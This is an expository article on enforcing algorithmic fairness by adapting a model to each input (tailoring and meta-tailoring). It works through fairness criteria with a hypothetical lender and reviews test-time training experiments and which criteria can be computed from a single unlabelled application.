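# Enforcing fairness by adapting a model to each input: methods and the guarantees they would need

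## The 2021 suggestion and the fairness criteria it concerns

Lenders, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help make decisions about people. Research on algorithmic fairness tries to keep those models from disadvantaging anyone because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. The usual remedies change the training data, the training procedure or the model's outputs. Another possibility is to adjust the model itself for each person, after receiving that person's data and before issuing the decision. *Tailoring*, a 2021 paper by Alet, Bauza and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, raised this possibility in a few lines near the end.

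Their paper is about tailoring, a general technique for adapting a trained model to a single query, meaning the input for which someone wants a prediction now, such as one loan application. Tailoring shifts the model's parameters slightly to reduce an unsupervised objective, which can be computed without the correct answer, and then predicts with the shifted parameters. The authors argued that guarantees on the prediction become easier to obtain because the adjustment happens at the query itself. They suggested fairness as one possible use, where "the unsupervised objective could enforce specific criteria at the query or related inputs", but added that more research would have to make the assertion "formal and practical".

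They also did not test the idea, and none of their experiments measures fairness. The mechanism worked on the other problems they tried: the motion of planets and of a pendulum, image classification, and resistance to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error).

A model in this sense is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction, and its parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training sets. For a lender, $x$ might hold an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the prediction might be the chance of repayment. Training searches for parameters that make a loss small, the loss being a measure of how far the predictions lie from the known outcomes $y_i$ of $n$ past cases. A developer who wants the model to have some further property can add an auxiliary objective with a weight $\alpha$:

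$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^n L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^n L_{\text{aux}}(\theta, x_i)$$

The auxiliary sum contains no outcome $y_i$, and tailoring depends on that. Alet and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts how planets will move. The predicted motion should conserve energy and momentum, which can be checked using only the input and the prediction, even for a planetary system whose future nobody has observed. Similarly, when an application arrives, a lender doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay.

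### Four criteria and a small lender

*Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) gives everyday examples of the two families of fairness definitions. Group fairness requires, for example, that average loan approval rates be similar across ethnicities. Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly, so two applicants whose résumés differ only in the name should get the same outcome.

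A hypothetical lender has twenty applicants, ten in group 0 and ten in group 1. Eight applicants in group 0 and four in group 1 would repay a loan. The lender's model approves seven applicants in group 0, six of whom would repay, and three in group 1, two of whom would repay. Here $A$ is the applicant's group, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $\hat Y=1$ means the model approves the applicant.

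Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1 \mid A=0\} = \Pr\{\hat Y=1 \mid A=1\}$$

The lender fails demographic parity by a wide margin, approving 70% of one group and 30% of the other. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to making demographic parity the goal. First, the approval rates can match even if the lender picks capable borrowers in one group and incapable ones in the other. Here the lender could reach 70% in both groups by approving four more people in group 1, all of whom will default. Something like this can happen without malice when the training data include few cases from one group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever repayment rates differ. In this example, a lender who knew the future would approve eight people in one group and four in the other.

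Hardt and colleagues proposed criteria that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay, and requires equal true-positive rates:

$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=1\} = \Pr\{\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=1\}$$

The lender approves six of eight such people in group 0 and two of four in group 1, so 75% against 50%. Approving one more of them in group 1 closes the difference. Equalized odds extends the requirement to the people who would default, so that false-positive rates must match as well:

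$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\}, \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The lender approves one of the two future defaulters in group 0 and one of the six in group 1. If it refuses both of these applicants and keeps the extra approval, equalized odds holds, but the approval rates are still 60% and 30%.

| Decisions | Approval rate (group 0 / 1) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
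|---|---|---|---|
| Model as trained | 70% / 30% | 75% / 50% | 50% / 17% |
| Four defaulters added in group 1 | 70% / 70% | 75% / 50% | 50% / 83% |
| One repayer added in group 1 | 70% / 40% | 75% / 75% | 50% / 17% |
| The same, with both defaulters refused | 60% / 30% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Perfect foresight | 80% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Even the row that satisfies equalized odds can contain a plain injustice. Suppose the one repayer whom the lender still refuses in group 1 has the same income, debts and payment history as somebody it approves in group 0. No rate in the table registers this. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, built their definition around such pairs. They start from a fair metric $d(x,x')$, a distance that is near 0 for people who are alike for the decision at hand and near 1 for people who are very different. The classifier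 $M$ assigns each person a probability for each outcome, and individual fairness requires

$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x,x') \quad \text{for every pair } x, x'$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision one can take $D$ to be the difference between the two approval probabilities. If the metric puts the two applicants 0.1 apart, approval probabilities of 0.80 and 0.72 are acceptable. A firm yes to one and a firm no to the other differ by 1 and break the rule. This explains why Dwork and colleagues let the classifier randomise: a hard cut-off always separates some people who stand almost side by side.

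This definition depends heavily on the metric, and Dwork and colleagues call the metric's availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, in public and open to revision. They also showed that individual fairness delivers demographic parity exactly when the two groups are close under the metric, as measured by the Earthmover distance (roughly, how far one would have to shift the members of one group to make it look like the other). In the invented lender's case, a metric that tracked ability to repay would probably put the groups well apart, and individual fairness would then permit unequal approval rates. Choosing between these criteria means deciding what the lender owes people, which no optimisation method can settle.

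### Fair on the training data, unfair to the next applicant

Whatever the criterion, a developer can measure it only on the cases at hand. The difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data is the generalisation gap, and fairness has one too. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define it for demographic parity as the expected difference between the disparity on fresh data and the disparity on the training sample:

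$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\text{new}}(W) - \Delta_{\text{train}}(W)\big]$$

Here $W$ is the trained model and $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions. They measured this on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending, with gender as the protected attribute. An ordinary model and three fairness-penalised ones all showed a noticeable gap, especially when training data were scarce. Some penalties narrowed the gap slightly, but others widened it, sometimes to twice that of the ordinary model.

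Part of the cause is that changing one record can move the measured disparity by up to $\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes, as Laakom and colleagues show. This is 0.17 for the lender's two groups of ten applicants, and 0.30 if the same twenty people are split into groups of eighteen and two. Their upper bound on the gap grows with this quantity and with the amount of information the trained model retains about its sample. According to a theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), a disparity measured in training carries over to the population under similar conditions: the model's dependence on its sample is limited, and neither group is vanishingly small.

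Large neural networks fit their training data so closely that a fairness penalty may have almost no disparity to reduce. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its performance on men and women by AUC, a score on which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. With a penalty for unequal odds, the average difference between the sexes was 0.002 on the training images and 0.087 on the test images. Without a penalty, it was 0.002 and 0.047. The test set has only 234 images, so the test figures should be read with some caution. On the roughly 44,700 validation images, the difference was 0.007 with or without the penalty. The safer reading is that the penalty did not help new patients, and it may have done harm. A penalty on unequal losses reduced the test difference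 to 0.028 but increased the disparity between age groups.

One known remedy is to enforce the criterion on data the model has not trained on, as proposed in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018). When Cherepanova and colleagues computed their penalties on held-out images, the test differences were between 0.054 and 0.091, all higher than for the network with no penalty.

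Tailoring avoids this difficulty. An auxiliary objective that a developer minimises only on training data may be large at the query. Alet and colleagues point out that if the system minimises the objective at the query itself, that objective has no generalisation gap left. The argument is sound, but it concerns only the value of the objective. In their planetary example, a network that predicts no change conserves energy and momentum perfectly but is wrong. Similarly, a lender that refuses everybody satisfies all four of the fairness definitions above. A fairness objective is therefore useful only in combination with something that keeps the prediction near an accurate one. In tailoring, the trained parameters from which the adjustment starts have to do this.

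### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Reviews sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by reweighting or resampling (*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2026). In-processing changes the training, usually through constraints or penalties like those in the X-ray experiment. Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues gave an early version for a yes-or-no model and two groups. Their corrected rule consists of four approval probabilities, one for each combination of the model's answer and the applicant's group. A linear program finds the probabilities that satisfy equalized odds while minimizing the loss from errors. Finding them requires past data with outcomes and group membership, but applying them to a new person requires only the model's answer and the person's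 group. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) notes a weakness in each approach. Pre-processing can amplify bias. In-processing relies on soft penalties and proxies, so it cannot guarantee that the constraint holds. Post-processing adjusts a model trained without regard to fairness, which may not generalise well once the constraint is imposed.

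Adaptation at the query fits none of these headings well. It takes place after training, as post-processing does. But post-processing, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes it, treats the model as a static, opaque object, while tailoring needs access to the parameters and changes them for one prediction. *FairNet* (2025) presents a related method, in which a detector flags inputs that probably come from a minority group and the system corrects its treatment of them. One version works without group labels. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it reduced the equalized-odds difference from 10.6% to 7.5% and left accuracy at 95.8%. The detector found about 74% of the minority cases and wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest. The method therefore improved fairness on average but gives no guarantee for the quarter of minority cases that the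 detector missed.

Making the 2021 suggestion formal and practical requires answering two questions. The first is which criteria can yield an objective for a single application whose outcome is unknown. Three of the four definitions above are rates over many people, and two of those three refer to repayment. The second question is what would count as a guarantee. Reducing an objective at one query establishes something about one person's prediction, but fairness compares that prediction with the one somebody else would receive, which under tailoring comes from a differently adjusted model.

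## How a model is adapted to a single input

Tailoring adds a short optimisation to the moment of prediction. A developer has already trained a model, whose parameters are $\hat\theta$, and a query $x$ arrives. In the procedure of Alet and colleagues, the system first makes a provisional prediction with $\hat\theta$ and computes the label-free objective, $L_{\text{tailor}}$, for it. Next it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the objective fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way:

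$$\theta_x = \hat\theta - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{tailor}}(x, \hat\theta)$$

The developer chooses the step size $\lambda$. The system may repeat the step a few times, each time starting from the latest parameters. It then answers with $f_{\theta_x}(x)$, discards $\theta_x$ and returns to $\hat\theta$ for the next query. Because of this reset, one applicant's result doesn't depend on who applied before. Only the small size and number of the steps keep $\theta_x$ close to $\hat\theta$, since the objective contains no term that does so.

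In an invented example, two carts collide, and a model with a single parameter $w$ predicts their momenta afterwards as $6w$ and $4w$, where the 6 and the 4 come from the input. After training, $w$ is 1.1, so the predictions are 6.6 and 4.4. They add up to 11, but the carts had a total momentum of 10 before the collision, and a collision conserves momentum. The objective is the squared violation, $(10w-10)^2$. Its gradient at $w=1.1$ is 20, so with a step size of 0.0025 the first step lowers $w$ to 1.05 and the second to 1.025. Further steps approach $w=1$, where the predictions are 6 and 4.

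Another option is to leave $w$ unchanged and correct the two predictions directly. The objective weights the two predictions equally, so this output optimisation subtracts 0.5 from each, giving 6.1 and 3.9. Both this correction and tailoring conserve momentum exactly. Tailoring is more accurate if the true momenta are 6 and 4, because then the error was in $w$. It is slightly less accurate if they are 6.6 and 3.4. The objective can't be used to distinguish these cases, so tailoring also depends on the assumption that the trained parameters contain useful information about which corrections are plausible.

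### Training for what happens after the adjustment

Ordinary training looks for parameters that predict well as they stand. Tailoring then moves them, and nothing in the training ensures that the new values predict well too. Meta-tailoring addresses this by rehearsing the adjustment on every training example. Let $\tau(\theta, L_{\text{tailor}}, x)$ stand for the parameters that tailoring reaches from $\theta$ at the input $x$. Training then looks for the best starting point:

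$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n L_{\text{task}}\big(f_{\tau(\theta, L_{\text{tailor}}, x_i)}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The computation has two nested loops. With a single tailoring step, the inner loop adjusts the parameters separately for each training example:

$$\theta_{x_i} = \theta - \lambda_{\text{tailor}} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{tailor}}(x_i, \theta)$$

The outer loop compares the resulting predictions with the known outcomes and improves the common starting point:

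$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_{\text{task}} \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{\text{task}}\big(f_{\theta_{x_i}}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The outcomes $y_i$ appear only in the outer loop, so the system can run the inner loop alone once the model is in use. This two-loop structure comes from meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Meta-learning normally uses the same loss in both loops but different examples, whereas meta-tailoring uses the same example in both loops but different losses.

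The outer loop minimises only the task loss, so it doesn't need the weight $\alpha$ that balanced accuracy against the auxiliary objective in ordinary training. Alet and colleagues count this as an advantage because the developer ultimately wants accuracy. The advantage is less clear for fairness, because the outer loop can select a starting point from which the inner steps barely reduce unfairness if that gives the highest accuracy. A lender that meta-tailors its model would therefore have to measure both accuracy and the fairness objective after the inner steps.

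### Adjusting one per cent of the network

Graphics processors are fast because they apply the same weights to many inputs at once, whereas tailoring gives every input its own weights. CNGrad, the algorithm that Alet and colleagues designed for this problem, keeps the large weight matrices common to all queries and attaches two numbers to each hidden unit. If unit $k$ produces the value $h_k(x)$, the next layer receives

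$$\gamma_k h_k(x) + \beta_k$$

Every scale $\gamma_k$ starts at 1 and every shift $\beta_k$ at 0, so a developer can add them to a trained model without changing its predictions. The inner loop adjusts only the scales and shifts, which make up about 1% of the network, and the outer loop trains everything else. Each query in a batch has its own scales and shifts. Alet and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adjusting only the scales and shifts can bring the tailoring objective as low as adjusting the whole network could, but they do not prove that gradient descent will find the values that achieve this.

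With $s$ steps, a prediction takes about $2s+1$ times as long as an ordinary one, or 21 times as long for ten steps. If the system adjusts only the last layer of a network with $H$ layers that each take the same time, the factor falls to $1+2s/H$, or 1.4 for ten steps and fifty layers.

In CNGrad, the network's weights affect the final prediction both directly and indirectly, by determining which way the inner steps move the scales and shifts. The second-order version of CNGrad accounts for both effects when it updates the weights. The first-order version ignores the indirect effect, so it is faster and more stable but only approximates the meta-tailoring formula.

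### Test-time training and older relatives

The best-known related method, from *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020), was designed to help image classifiers handle data that has changed since training, such as photographs spoiled by noise, blur or snow, rather than to enforce fairness. The network has a shared lower part and two branches. One branch names the object in the picture, and the other predicts whether the picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels because the system rotates the pictures itself. When a new image arrives, the system takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which change the shared part. It then names the object and discards the changes. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

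Sun and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers had collected to imitate a standard test set as closely as possible. An ordinary network misclassified 17.4% of them. Adding the rotation task during training reduced this to 16.7%, and adapting to each image reduced it to 15.9%. In another test on video frames, adaptation did not help with aeroplanes. Most of the aeroplane images they inspected had black margins that revealed the rotation, and even a person often cannot tell which way up an aeroplane in the sky should be.

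The rotation task is useful only when a step that improves the rotation branch also improves recognition. Sun and colleagues proved that, for smooth, convex losses, a small enough step reduces the main loss if the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions. Their networks aren't convex, but the pattern held across 75 test sets, where the similarity of the gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement. Fairness is a goal in itself, so a lender might want to take a step that improves it even where the gradients point in opposing directions. The same calculation predicts that such a step would reduce accuracy.

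Tailoring also differs from test-time training in how more data affects it. Test-time training that adapts a model to snowy photographs works better with more of them. Tailoring aims to make one prediction satisfy a condition, which is harder when the same parameters must also satisfy it for thousands of other inputs.

Both methods resemble older ones. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, trace the idea of adapting a model at test time to Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who advised against solving a more general problem than the one at hand. Transductive learning follows this advice by using the labelled data and the current queries together to produce answers for those queries only. A lender using it one application at a time would have to repeat the whole training for each applicant. Local learning takes less computation because it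 fits a small model to only the past cases nearest to the query. However, it needs those cases and their outcomes at prediction time, and it usually measures nearness on the raw inputs. Tailoring does most of its computing in advance and needs no stored cases.

### Five planets

Alet and colleagues compared several of these options on a problem where the auxiliary condition is exactly true. They simulated systems of five planets moving in a plane under gravity, and kept only those that ran for 200 time steps without a collision or an escape. The network receives the position, velocity and mass of each planet, 25 numbers in all, and predicts the state one time step later. The tailoring objective measures how much total energy $E$ and total momentum $P$ change between the input $x$ and the predicted state $\hat x$:

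$$L_{\text{tailor}} = \big|E(\hat x) - E(x)\big| + 10\,\big\|P(\hat x) - P(x)\big\|_1$$

The factor of 10 brings the two terms to a similar size. The ordinary network is a fair baseline because its training already included a penalty on the same violations, with a weight tuned for that network. The experiment therefore tests how much it helps to apply the objective at each query as well as in training. Improvement in the table means the reduction in squared error on test data relative to this network.

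| Method | Steps at prediction | Test error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0.041 | – |
| Output optimisation | 50 | 0.041 | 0.7% |
| Test-time training on 6,400 queries together | 50 | 0.040 | 3.6% |
| Tailoring | 1 | 0.040 | 1.9% |
| Tailoring | 5 | 0.039 | 6.3% |
| Tailoring | 10 | 0.038 | 7.5% |
| Meta-tailoring | 0 | 0.030 | 26.3% |
| Meta-tailoring | 1 | 0.029 | 29.9% |
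| Meta-tailoring | 5 | 0.027 | 35.3% |
| Meta-tailoring | 10 | 0.026 | 36.0% |

Each method had only two runs, and the standard errors for meta-tailoring are about three percentage points. The gap between tailoring and meta-tailoring is far too large to be noise, but the gap between five and ten steps of meta-tailoring could be.

Output optimisation reduced violations of the conservation laws at nearly every step size that Alet and colleagues tried, but it hardly made the predictions more accurate. A lender that cares only about meeting a criterion could therefore edit the score without changing the model. The reason to change the parameters is that many different predictions satisfy the same criterion, and tailoring tends to reach a more accurate one. Test-time training used the same objective with one set of parameters for all 6,400 queries and achieved about half the gain of ten tailoring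 steps, which supports the point about numbers of queries.

Most of the benefit of meta-tailoring appears before the model adapts to any input. With no adaptation steps at prediction, every query gets the same parameters, and the error is already 26% lower. Ten steps remove about 13% of the remaining error. Alet and colleagues point out that the two networks have almost the same number of parameters and both can overfit the data, so extra capacity doesn't explain the difference. They conjecture that including the adaptation in training leads to a model that generalises better. This could happen because the weights have to work under many slightly different scales and shifts, which discourages solutions that depend on exact values.

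The results of the two versions of CNGrad fit this explanation. The second-order version accounts for how the weights direct the physics steps, so it should do better than the first-order version if the main benefit comes from learning to exploit those steps. It did not do better, improving on ordinary training by about 20%, while the table gives the first-order version's results. This evidence is weak, though, because the second-order version was unstable at the larger step size and needed one ten times smaller.

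The 26% gain is the wrong kind for fairness. A lender could get it by judging everybody with one model, with no extra computation per applicant, but the system would then check nothing when it judges each applicant, and the argument for adapting to each person would no longer apply.

### A law that is only roughly true

Alet and colleagues also used measurements of a real pendulum, which conserves energy only imperfectly. They compared an ordinary network, a Hamiltonian neural network, which has energy conservation built in, and a meta-tailored version of the ordinary network whose objective was to conserve energy. The Hamiltonian network did better than the ordinary one, and the meta-tailored network, which took three steps towards conservation and then stopped, predicted the motion best. The networks differ in design as well as in how strictly they enforce conservation, so the comparison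 doesn't isolate the effect of partial enforcement. Still, a plausible explanation is that a model that conserves energy perfectly cannot describe a pendulum that is losing it.

A fairness criterion may be approximate in the same way. If a panel of experts has estimated the fair metric from a few hundred comparisons, some pairs of applicants will be closer or further apart in the metric than they should be. Enforcing the estimate exactly would also enforce its errors, so taking only a few steps might come closer to what the panel intended.

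In the pendulum experiment, Alet and colleagues tried four step sizes and up to three steps, and chose the combination that best predicted the recorded motion over long stretches of the training data. The recordings let them judge how far to trust the law. A lender has no comparable record of which decisions would have been fair. If it chose the number of steps by how well the model predicts past repayments, it would select for accuracy and weaken enforcement most where the criterion conflicts with the historical data. Those may be the cases the criterion was meant to correct. Stopping early also leaves some violation in place, so the lender would have to state how much it tolerates and check that each decision stays within that limit.

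### When adaptation hurts

In a third experiment, on small photographs from CIFAR-10, the objective was agreement between altered copies of one image. Alet and colleagues started from a network that others had designed to give similar internal representations to differently cropped and coloured versions of a picture. For each query, they generated 16 such versions and took three steps to bring their representations closer together. They changed the representations directly because this was somewhat more stable than adjusting scales and shifts and gave slightly larger gains. They trained the final classifying layer on representations adjusted in the same way. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, roughly as much as from doubling the number of labelled photographs.

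Alet and colleagues also tried test-time training with the rotation task on the same data, without preparing the final layer for the changes. It reduced accuracy at every step size, and larger steps did more harm. They say one reason is that the final layer received representations unlike those it had trained on. In the original experiments of Sun and colleagues, the test photographs differed from the training ones, so even unadapted representations were unfamiliar to the final layer and adaptation could do less harm. The two methods also pursue different objectives, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from not preparing the final layer. Plain tailoring did help with the planets, even though that model hadn't been prepared for adaptation either. A lender that adds a fairness objective to a finished model could see either result, and would have to test it on applicants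 with known outcomes to find out which.

### Test-time training since 2021

These experiments used networks that are small by today's standards, and the field has grown quickly. Xiao and Snoek review more than 400 papers, most of them about inputs that have changed since training. They place tailoring in a small group of methods that use meta-learning to make the auxiliary task help with the main one. A more recent review by Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, also covers adaptation where the data have not changed, for example to personalise a model or to let it remember a long text. Such updates now use signals such as agreement between predictions on altered copies of the input, reconstruction of hidden parts of the input, and the model's own confidence. Niu and colleagues recommend updating the smallest part of the model that can handle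 the expected change, and avoiding lasting updates when the signal is unreliable. They conclude that theory does not guarantee that adaptation helps in every case. Existing results depend on the objective, the update rule and how well the objective matches the task.

Hospital records are more like loan applications than photographs are, because each case is a row of measurements that differ greatly in importance. Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, predicted which intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. For each patient, their system hides some of the measurements, more often those that matter for the main prediction, and adjusts the network to reconstruct them. It takes five adjustment steps and then resets the network. On three groups of patients, it ranked risk better than all the methods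 they compared it with, but the benefit was modest. At two hospitals, the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, fell from 0.089 without adaptation to 0.086 and 0.085.

Lu and Nemati also tried carrying the model's changes over from one patient to the next. At one of the hospitals and in a public dataset, performance rose at first and then fell as the model adapted to more patients, probably because noise from the individual updates accumulated. In lending, the same drift would mean that the model used to assess an applicant depended on the date of the application.

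*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-loop idea to language models, which predict the next token, a word or part of a word. These models normally use earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which requires a lot of computation for long documents. In the paper, the model instead trains on the document as it processes it, storing the content in part of the network. An outer loop treats each training text as if it were a new document and minimises the loss that remains after these updates. In a small experiment without attention, updating a conventionally trained network barely helped, but with the outer loop the network performed almost as well as one with full attention. In a larger experiment, the performance of models with three billion parameters kept pace with that of full attention as documents grew longer, and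 at 128,000 tokens they ran 2.7 times faster.

Other researchers have tried to use existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) makes layers already present in a language model the part that changes during use. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) notes that the reported gains in retrieving information from this method and that of Tandon and colleagues came after tens of billions of tokens of training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) presents an add-on for released models that raised the scores of four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER, a test of handling long texts.

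When a language model is adapted to a document, the updates can use the same loss as the task itself, because the model gets the correct answer to each prediction as soon as it reads the next token. A lender doesn't yet know whether an applicant will repay, so a fairness objective can use only the information on the application form.

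## Which fairness criteria can be computed from one unlabelled input

When an application arrives, the lender has the application, the lender's own model and any records it has kept. The lender can use a fairness criterion as a label-free objective only if it can calculate the criterion from these. Depending on the criterion, the calculation may require the true label (whether the applicant would repay), the model's predictions for other people, the protected attribute or a fair metric.

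The table compares the criteria on these four needs and includes three criteria introduced here. Equality between counterparts requires the same prediction for a person and a hypothetical person who differs only in protected attributes. Predictive parity holds when approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. Calibration within groups holds when, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score.

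| Criterion | True label | Predictions for others | Protected attribute | Fair metric | Is one unlabelled input enough? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality between counterparts | No | For hypothetical people only | Yes, as an input to change | No | Yes | – |
| Metric-based individual fairness | No | For real or generated neighbours | Only to build the metric | Yes | Yes, for the neighbours checked | – |
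| Demographic parity | No | For both groups | Yes | No | No | A batch or a running count |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | Yes | For both groups | Yes | No | No | The same, with known or estimated labels |
| Predictive parity, calibration within groups | Yes | For both groups | Yes | No | No | The same, with known or estimated labels |

### Equality between counterparts

Let $s$ be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1, and let $n$ be everything else on the application. The lender runs the model on both versions of the applicant and squares the difference:

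$$L_{\text{tailor}}(x,\theta) = \big(f_\theta(n,1) - f_\theta(n,0)\big)^2$$

Computing this gap requires no outcome and no data from any other real person. The lender doesn't need to know which value of $s$ is the applicant's own, because the gap is the same either way. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) states the criterion for yes-or-no decisions, which must agree for every combination of protected attributes. The objective uses probabilities instead because yes-or-no decisions provide no useful gradient for gradient descent. A gap of zero guarantees equal decisions, but a small gap doesn't, since the two probabilities may lie on opposite sides of the approval threshold.

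Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured such gaps in a model that detects toxic comments. The model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their measure for a single comment is the average absolute difference between the model's prediction for that comment and its predictions for versions with other identity terms. They also added a penalty to the training loss for differences in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and this reduced the gaps without significantly harming accuracy. They applied the penalty in training, but its formula would work just as well at query time.

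Some refinements of counterfactual fairness can't be computed from one unlabelled input because they depend on labels, which the system lacks at the query. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is more plausibly an insult than "That's so straight", so a fair model may treat the two differently. They expected pairs like this to be rarer among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, and in one version they penalized differences in the model's output only for those comments. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) similarly penalizes the squared logit gap between a patient and their counterfactual counterpart only when both have the same outcome, with a causal model supplying the counterpart's outcome.

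If the model does not take $s$ as an input, the gap is zero however unfair the model is. Hardt and colleagues call leaving out $s$ "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because other features can reveal the attribute. Those features also complicate the comparison when the model does use $s$. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) explains that residential segregation links postcodes to race, so changing an applicant's race but not their postcode may produce a profile that hardly anyone in the population has. The paper compares applicants with real people from the other group who have similar finances, but does not claim that this isolates the causal effect of group membership. A lender would need stored applications to make this comparison.

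*Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) offers a measure for a single deployed prediction that accounts for features related to protected status. It multiplies each feature's influence on the prediction by its influence on the person's protected status, then sums the products. The result can therefore be high for a model that relies on postcodes, even if the model never uses race directly. The calculation doesn't need the person's actual outcome, but it does require an earlier estimate of how the features relate to protected status.

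### Neighbours under a fair metric

Metric-based individual fairness limits the difference between two predictions to the distance between the two people. For a query $x$ and a set of neighbours $N(x)$, the lender can penalise only the excess over that limit:

$$L_{\text{tailor}}(x,\theta) = \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \max\big(0,\; |f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x')| - d(x,x')\big)^2$$

If a neighbour is 0.1 away and the two approval probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60, the difference exceeds the limit by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the objective.

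The neighbours can be real people, as in the family of audits that *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) describes. These audits find an individual's nearest neighbours under the metric, compare the model's prediction for the individual with its prediction for each neighbour, and combine the comparisons into one score. They use the neighbours' data and predictions but not their outcomes, so a lender could use the same calculation as an objective. But an unusual applicant's nearest neighbour may be far away, in which case the metric allows a large difference between their predictions. The lender can instead generate neighbours by making changes to the application that are small under the metric. If the metric puts counterparts at distance zero, these neighbours include the applicant's counterpart, whose term in the sum is the squared gap above.

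Neither kind of neighbour covers every possible comparison. *SenSeI* (2020) notes that data generally cannot reveal violations confined to a set of inputs with probability zero, and adopts a variant of the definition based on the distribution of inputs. At a single query, only pairs that include the applicant matter, but there are still infinitely many of them if income can take any value. An objective of zero therefore means that the lender found no violation among the neighbours it checked, which is weaker than a certificate.

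### Why a single decision has no group rate

If the lender approves one applicant from group 1, the approval rate is 100% in group 1 and undefined in group 0, where nobody has applied. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) calculate demographic parity over a sequence of decisions from the number of applicants and approvals in each group. They set the bias to zero when a rate is undefined. This convention is reasonable for long sequences, but it would make every decision count as perfectly fair when taken alone.

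A better objective for single predictions would not solve the problem. Suppose a rule assigns each applicant a probability without information about the others, and must satisfy demographic parity whatever the two groups contain. If it gave one applicant in group 0 a different probability from one in group 1, parity would fail when group 0 contained only copies of the first applicant and group 1 only copies of the second. The rule must therefore give everyone the same probability.

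Demographic parity is simple to compute for a batch of applicants. Troxell and colleagues write it as the difference between two groups' average predictions, which requires group membership but no labels. When people apply one at a time, a running count can replace the batch. The lender from the earlier example has approved seven of ten applicants in group 0 and three of ten in group 1. If the next applicant is from group 1, approval would raise that group's rate to 36% and refusal would lower it to 27%. Approval would therefore bring the two groups' rates closer together, whatever the applicant's finances. Using a running count also makes the decision depend on who applied earlier.

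The lender could also store old applications and use them as the batch. For each new application, it would adjust the parameters until the two groups' average predictions on the stored applications matched. This is computable, but it equalises average predictions among people whom the lender never judges with those parameters.

### Criteria that depend on the outcome

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, so the lender needs a label for the applicant and everyone else in the comparison. The version that Cano and colleagues use assumes that each person's true label becomes known after the decision. Lenders usually learn the labels only of approved applicants, since nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Using only observed outcomes doesn't help, because everyone known to have repaid was approved, which makes the true-positive rate 100%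 in both groups.

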